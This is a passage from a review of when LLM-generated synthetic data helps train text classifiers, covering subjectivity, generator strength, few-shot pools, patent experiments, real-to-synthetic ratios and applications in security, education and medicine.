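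Li and colleagues also tested whether subjectivity matters within a task. They had crowd workers label 50 test texts per class and calculated the agreement on each text *i*:

$$a_i=\frac{\max_y n_{iy}}{K_i}$$

Here *n*ᵢᵧ is the number of workers who chose label *y*, and *K*ᵢ is the number who labelled the text. If six of eight workers call a tweet ironic, the agreement is 0.75. On eight of the ten tasks, BERT trained on zero-shot data became more accurate as the researchers restricted the test to texts with higher agreement. The exceptions were sarcastic headlines and financial news, where accuracy was low at every level of agreement.

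BERT trained on real data usually showed the same trend more weakly. Texts that people disagree about are therefore harder for both classifiers, and somewhat more so for the one trained on generated data. The rank correlations between agreement and accuracy were often above 0.85, but they are weaker evidence than they appear because each stricter test used a subset of the previous test's texts, so neighbouring results were bound to be similar.

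### Taste or convention?

Crowd workers hardly agreed on which texts were humorous. About seven of them judged each short text, and on average 68% chose the more common answer, where random guessing would give 66%. Agreement on irony and sarcasm was equally close to chance. Some workers may have been careless, since agreement was only 76% even on film reviews, most of which are plainly positive or negative. Still, BERT matched the dataset's humour labels 97% of the time after training on real examples, so the labels can't be simply a matter of taste. It must have learned a rule from those examples that was not obvious to people with brief instructions.

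The sarcastic headlines all come from The Onion, a satirical website, and the rest come from HuffPost. A classifier trained on real headlines can therefore score well by recognising each site's style and subjects. The prompts for GPT-3.5 mentioned neither site, so BERT may have scored 51.1 only because the generated headlines didn't resemble those from the two sites.

Some of the prompts were also contradictory. The headline prompt described GPT-3.5 as a journalist writing sarcastic headlines, even when the requested class was "not sarcastic". The financial news prompt specified "polar sentiments", even for the neutral class. Both instructions make wrong labels more likely, and these two tasks had the lowest zero-shot scores of the ten.

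Having only a few, very different classes may explain the small gaps on the objective tasks just as well as objectivity does. Li and colleagues used only three news topics and four relations, including "league" and "tributary", which are hard to confuse. When Ding and colleagues used 64 relations, classifiers trained on generated sentences scored 17 points below those trained on human-labelled ones.

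The few-shot scores also suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked information about how the texts had been labelled. Real examples raised the humour score from 56.0 to 86.9. Such examples can show a generator what the dataset's humorous and serious texts look like, although they cannot settle matters of taste.

Dataset quirks are not the whole explanation. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, tested for them in fact verification, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim. They trained models on some datasets and tested them on another, so the models could not benefit from quirks shared by one dataset's training and test texts. Accuracy still fell as they replaced more of the human data with synthetic data.

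Language models may express emotion differently from people. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on human writing were often poor at recognising emotions in texts from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini. On irony, the best F1 score was 0.60. Classifiers trained and tested on generated texts did much better, so the models seem to express emotions consistently. The mismatch with human writing would also matter in the reverse case, where a developer trains on generated text and tests on human text.

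Li and colleagues suspect that the cause is a lack of variety in the generated texts. They measured how far each text was in meaning from its nearest neighbour. Generated texts were closer together than real ones, and the difference was larger on the six more subjective tasks. This is consistent with their explanation, but it could also happen if the generator lacked information about what kinds of text the class contains.

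Generated data can help with subjective classes if the prompt defines them well. In *PromptAug* (2025), data generated from prompts built around class definitions improved classification on two small datasets about conflict between people. Some of the generated texts still had the wrong label, often because humour made their meaning ambiguous.

### Have newer generators narrowed the gap?

GPT-3.5 may also have been too weak to recognise irony or humour. Li and colleagues asked it to classify the test texts of six tasks directly. They also trained BERT on texts that two smaller models generated zero-shot. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

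| Task | GPT-3.5 classifying directly | BERT on GPT-3.5's texts | BERT on Llama 2 7B's texts | BERT on GPT-2 Large's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 86.5 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 86.5 |
| Film reviews | 82.8 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Spam | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 86.4 |
| Emotion in tweets | 54.3 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 52.2 |
| Humour | 59.2 | 56.0 | 57.2 | 51.5 |
| Ironic tweets | 61.1 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 60.8 |

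When trained on GPT-3.5's texts, BERT always scored within five points of GPT-3.5 itself, and it could not learn to recognise classes that GPT-3.5 could not recognise. The two smaller generators had similar strengths and weaknesses.

Current models recognise irony far better than GPT-3.5 did. *Emo-Jev* (Zhang and Yu, 2026) tested five of them on what appears to be the same set of 784 tweets, with no examples in the prompt. When asked only for a label, they scored from 79.0 (GPT-6 Luna) to 87.0 (Qwen 3.7 Plus), compared with 61.1 for GPT-3.5 and 72.2 for BERT trained on real tweets. The dataset dates from 2018, so the models' training data may include some of the tweets and labels. On a different humour dataset, four of the five scored above 93.

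The same models did much worse on SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five grades, where the best score was 55.6. Better models seem to have solved irony recognition, but they still can't infer a labelling convention from the class names.

A model that can recognise a class may still write poor training texts for it, and nobody appears to have repeated the ten-task comparison with a 2026 generator. The closest results are mixed. When Pecher and colleagues used Llama-3 70B to generate English sarcasm data, human data led by up to 4 points. Its lead over few-shot data on the headlines was 26 points, although the datasets differ. On SST-5, RoBERTa-large scored at least 15 points lower when trained on texts from the newer open models that Lago and colleagues tested than when trained on human data. The gap has probably narrowed for classes that older generators could not recognise, but there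 is no sign that it has closed for finely graded ones.

Newer generators do not always produce better training data. *MisSynth* (2025) compares four generators for identifying logical fallacies in claims about science, with the language model Phi-4 as the classifier. Macro-F1 was 0.705 with data from GPT-5, 0.690 with o4-mini, 0.653 with GPT-4.1 and 0.621 with o3. Data from o3, a strong reasoning model, gave worse results than data from GPT-4.1, an older style of model.

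### How much real data the few-shot prompts used

In their few-shot experiments, Li and colleagues drew the prompt examples from a random 10% of the real training set. Depending on the task, this pool held about 286 ironic and ordinary tweets, 2,500 film reviews or 16,000 humorous and serious texts. Each prompt contained only a few examples, but thousands of prompts could together include most of the pool, far more than the handful of labelled texts that "few-shot" usually suggests.

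Training BERT on that pool alone gave better results than few-shot data on seven of the ten tasks. BERT scored 94.8 on humour and 76.1 on sarcastic headlines with the pool, compared with 86.9 and 63.6 with the generated texts. Its average over all ten tasks was 83.3 with the pool, 81.2 with the generated texts and 85.7 with both. More than half of the gain from combining them came from ironic tweets, and without that task, adding generated texts to the pool raised the average by only 1.1 points.

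The result for ironic tweets is hard to explain. BERT scored 67.3 with 10% of the real tweets and only 72.2 with all of them. The generated tweets brought it to 81.5, although GPT-3.5 itself scored only 61.1. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 is good at the creative writing that ironic tweets require. Its tweets may also have been clearer examples of irony than real ones, which often depend on context that BERT doesn't have. The examples in the prompt must have been essential, since tweets generated without them gave only 63.4. Kuo and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5's ironic tweets were better training data than real ones, so the result is probably not due to chance, but both studies used the same generator.

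### Patents with four amounts of real data

*When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) varied the amount of real data more systematically. The study sorted patents for assistive technology, such as hearing aids and smart wheelchairs, under 64 labels, and a patent could have several. Six open language models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters either paraphrased real patents or wrote new technical texts for a given set of labels, with three real examples in the prompt.

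The table shows results for BERT-for-Patents, a version of BERT for patent text, trained on real patents alone and on real patents plus the best synthetic set. The score is micro-F1, which pools all label decisions, so common labels have more influence.

| Real patents | Patents with a typical (median) label | Real only | With synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 3 | 0.120 | 0.702 |
| 781 | 15 | 0.239 | 0.763 |
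| 1,409 | 30 | 0.637 | 0.793 |
| 9,566 | 94 | 0.876 | 0.883 |

The gain falls from 0.58 to almost nothing as the amount of real data grows. The 0.239 in the second row is the average of five very uneven runs, two of which scored above 0.5 and two below 0.02, so part of the gain in that row comes from more reliable training.

With 165 patents, simply copying the real texts produced most of the gain. Yousefiramandi and Cooney copied the patents at random until the training set was as large as the one with synthetic texts, and BERT-for-Patents scored 0.678. The synthetic texts added only 0.024 to that, little more than the variation between runs. When a program reworded each patent 100 times, the score was 0.673, no better than with copying. This supports Piedboeuf and Langlais's view that rewording often helps only by making training longer.

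Copies helped ModernBERT less, however. Its score rose from 0.314 to 0.354 with copies, but to 0.622 with synthetic texts. A numerical fault affected some ModernBERT runs, so the exact difference is uncertain. Even so, extra training alone may not explain both classifiers' gains.

The same researchers tested whether synthetic texts that are more like real ones are more useful. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of the distance between two sets of embeddings:

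$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here *x* and *x′* are two real texts, *y* and *y′* are two synthetic ones, and *k* measures how similar two embeddings are. MMD is zero if the real and synthetic texts have the same distribution, and grows as they become less alike. With 165 real patents, MMD had a correlation of +0.95 with the change in the classifier's score, so less similar synthetic texts went with larger gains. The correlation was −0.50 with 781 patents, −0.73 with 1,409 and −0.05 with 9,566.

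The +0.95 correlation mostly reflects the difference between paraphrases and newly written texts, and doesn't mean that unrealistic text is better. With 165 patents, the generators produced only about 400 paraphrases, which were close to real patents but too few to train BERT-for-Patents. They also wrote 22,000 to 28,000 new texts, which were less like patents but numerous enough. With 1,409 patents, there were many more paraphrases, and closeness to real text became an advantage. Each correlation is based on only 14 synthetic sets, half of them paraphrases, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

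The gains also shrank outside patents as the amount of real data grew. On scientific abstracts with 336 possible labels, synthetic texts raised ModernBERT's score by 0.187 when there were 652 real abstracts, but by only 0.041 when there were 1,630.

### How much of the training set should be real

Yousefiramandi and Cooney also fixed the size of the training set and varied the proportion of real text. BERT-for-Patents did best with 20–30% real text, scoring 0.704, compared with 0.678 for copies of real patents alone and 0.290 for synthetic texts alone. This experiment used the same 165 patents, so the real portion must have contained many copies of each. The result is about how often to repeat scarce real texts, and does not show that 20–30% is enough when real text is plentiful.

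The exact proportion of real data may not matter much. Adding more than 20,000 synthetic texts to the 165 real patents made the training set less than 1% real, yet a classifier trained on it still scored 0.702. The score dropped sharply only when the set contained no real patents.

Ashok and May found the same pattern using distinct real examples instead of copies. They used GPT-3.5 to generate data for four fact-checking or similar datasets and four question-answering datasets, then trained Llama-3 8B on a fixed number of examples. On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples made little difference, but replacing the last 10% sharply reduced performance. In a training set of 5,000, including 125 human examples was reliably better than including none. The trends were similar when GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the data.

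They also estimated how many synthetic examples would match a small number of human ones. They fitted a curve to the scores *y* of models trained on *x* synthetic examples, then found the point on it that matched the score *y*\* reached after adding 200 human examples:

$$y=a_0+a_1\log x,\qquad x_{\text{equivalent}}=\exp\!\left(\frac{y^*-a_0}{a_1}\right)$$

On WANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, matching 200 human examples took about 17,700 more synthetic ones on average, or 88 for each human example. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the median was only 237 synthetic examples in total. Generation may still be cheaper at 88 to one, because in Ding and colleagues' film-review test a human-labelled sentence cost at least 240 times as much as a generated one. But the curve assumes that every doubling of the synthetic data brings the same gain, which cannot continue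 forever.

When real examples are plentiful, using more of them is better. Zhu and colleagues kept the training set the same size and found that performance fell gradually as the generated share rose, even when the generated texts made the set more varied. In that case, no mix does better than real data alone, because each synthetic text replaces a more useful real one.

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) describes spending a fixed budget of $13,000 on data for improving language models, where a human example cost about 130 times as much as a synthetic one. Spending 90% of the budget on human data would still buy 14 synthetic examples for every human one. None of the mixtures tested, which spent 95% to 99% of the budget on human data, beat the better of the two sources used alone. These models wrote answers and summaries instead of classifying texts, but the same budget calculation applies to buying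 training data for a classifier.

### Security, education and medicine

In security, examples of the harmful class are often scarce. Welsh and Edwards simulated this in 2023 by removing most of the offensive tweets, fake hotel reviews or spam messages from three training sets and replacing them with texts from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model. The generated texts helped most when 3–10% of the harmful examples remained (24 to 80 fake reviews or 22 to 75 spam messages). With 10% of the fake reviews kept, every version of the method had an F1 score of at least 0.87, while the best score without GPT-3 was 0.76. With 40% kept, the lead was only 0.02.

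When BERT was used to classify offensive tweets, adding generated texts made a negligible difference if at least 25% of the real examples were kept. Simple word edits usually made the classifier worse, and texts from GPT-3 without fine-tuning reduced its performance to below random guessing. But generators improved quickly. Li and colleagues' spam classifier scored 93.8 when trained on zero-shot data that GPT-3.5 wrote without fine-tuning.

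Malware has been harder to imitate. *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (2025) reports that detectors trained only on generated samples were much worse at recognising real malware. Adding generated samples to real ones generally lowered performance slightly. Training on real data alone already gave almost perfect results, with about 98% accuracy on one family of malware, so there was little room for improvement.

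One difficulty in education is that language models don't naturally make learners' mistakes. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) presents a generator fine-tuned to write essays with marked errors. With all the training data, a scorer trained on its essays did about as well on one collection as a scorer trained on authentic essays. Results were mixed with only 50 or 100 examples, which is when a teacher would most need synthetic essays.

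Generated course reviews contain some real information about students' opinions, but not enough to replace human ones. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, shuffling the labels among the synthetic reviews reduced micro-F1 from 0.276 to 0.182 for detecting which aspects a review discusses. The classifier had therefore learned something from the texts as well as how common each label is. Removing reviews that didn't fit their labels also reduced errors on one set of real student feedback.

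The medical evidence is encouraging but limited. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) tests whether reworded hospital notes help a classifier assign diagnosis codes. Adding Mistral's reworded notes to the real ones improved every F1 score on human-written notes. Micro-F1 for rare codes rose from 0.03 to 0.10, but the classifier is still far too unreliable to assign those codes by itself. The method also needs real patient notes to reword, so it does not help a hospital that cannot share them.

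Results can differ by task even within one narrow field. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compares generated and human-written software requirements, which describe what a program should do. Classifiers trained on the best synthetic data scored 7.8 points higher than those trained on human data at identifying security requirements and 15.4 points higher at classifying defects. They scored 7.9 points lower on quality requirements, such as speed or ease of use, and 9.5 points lower on functional ones.
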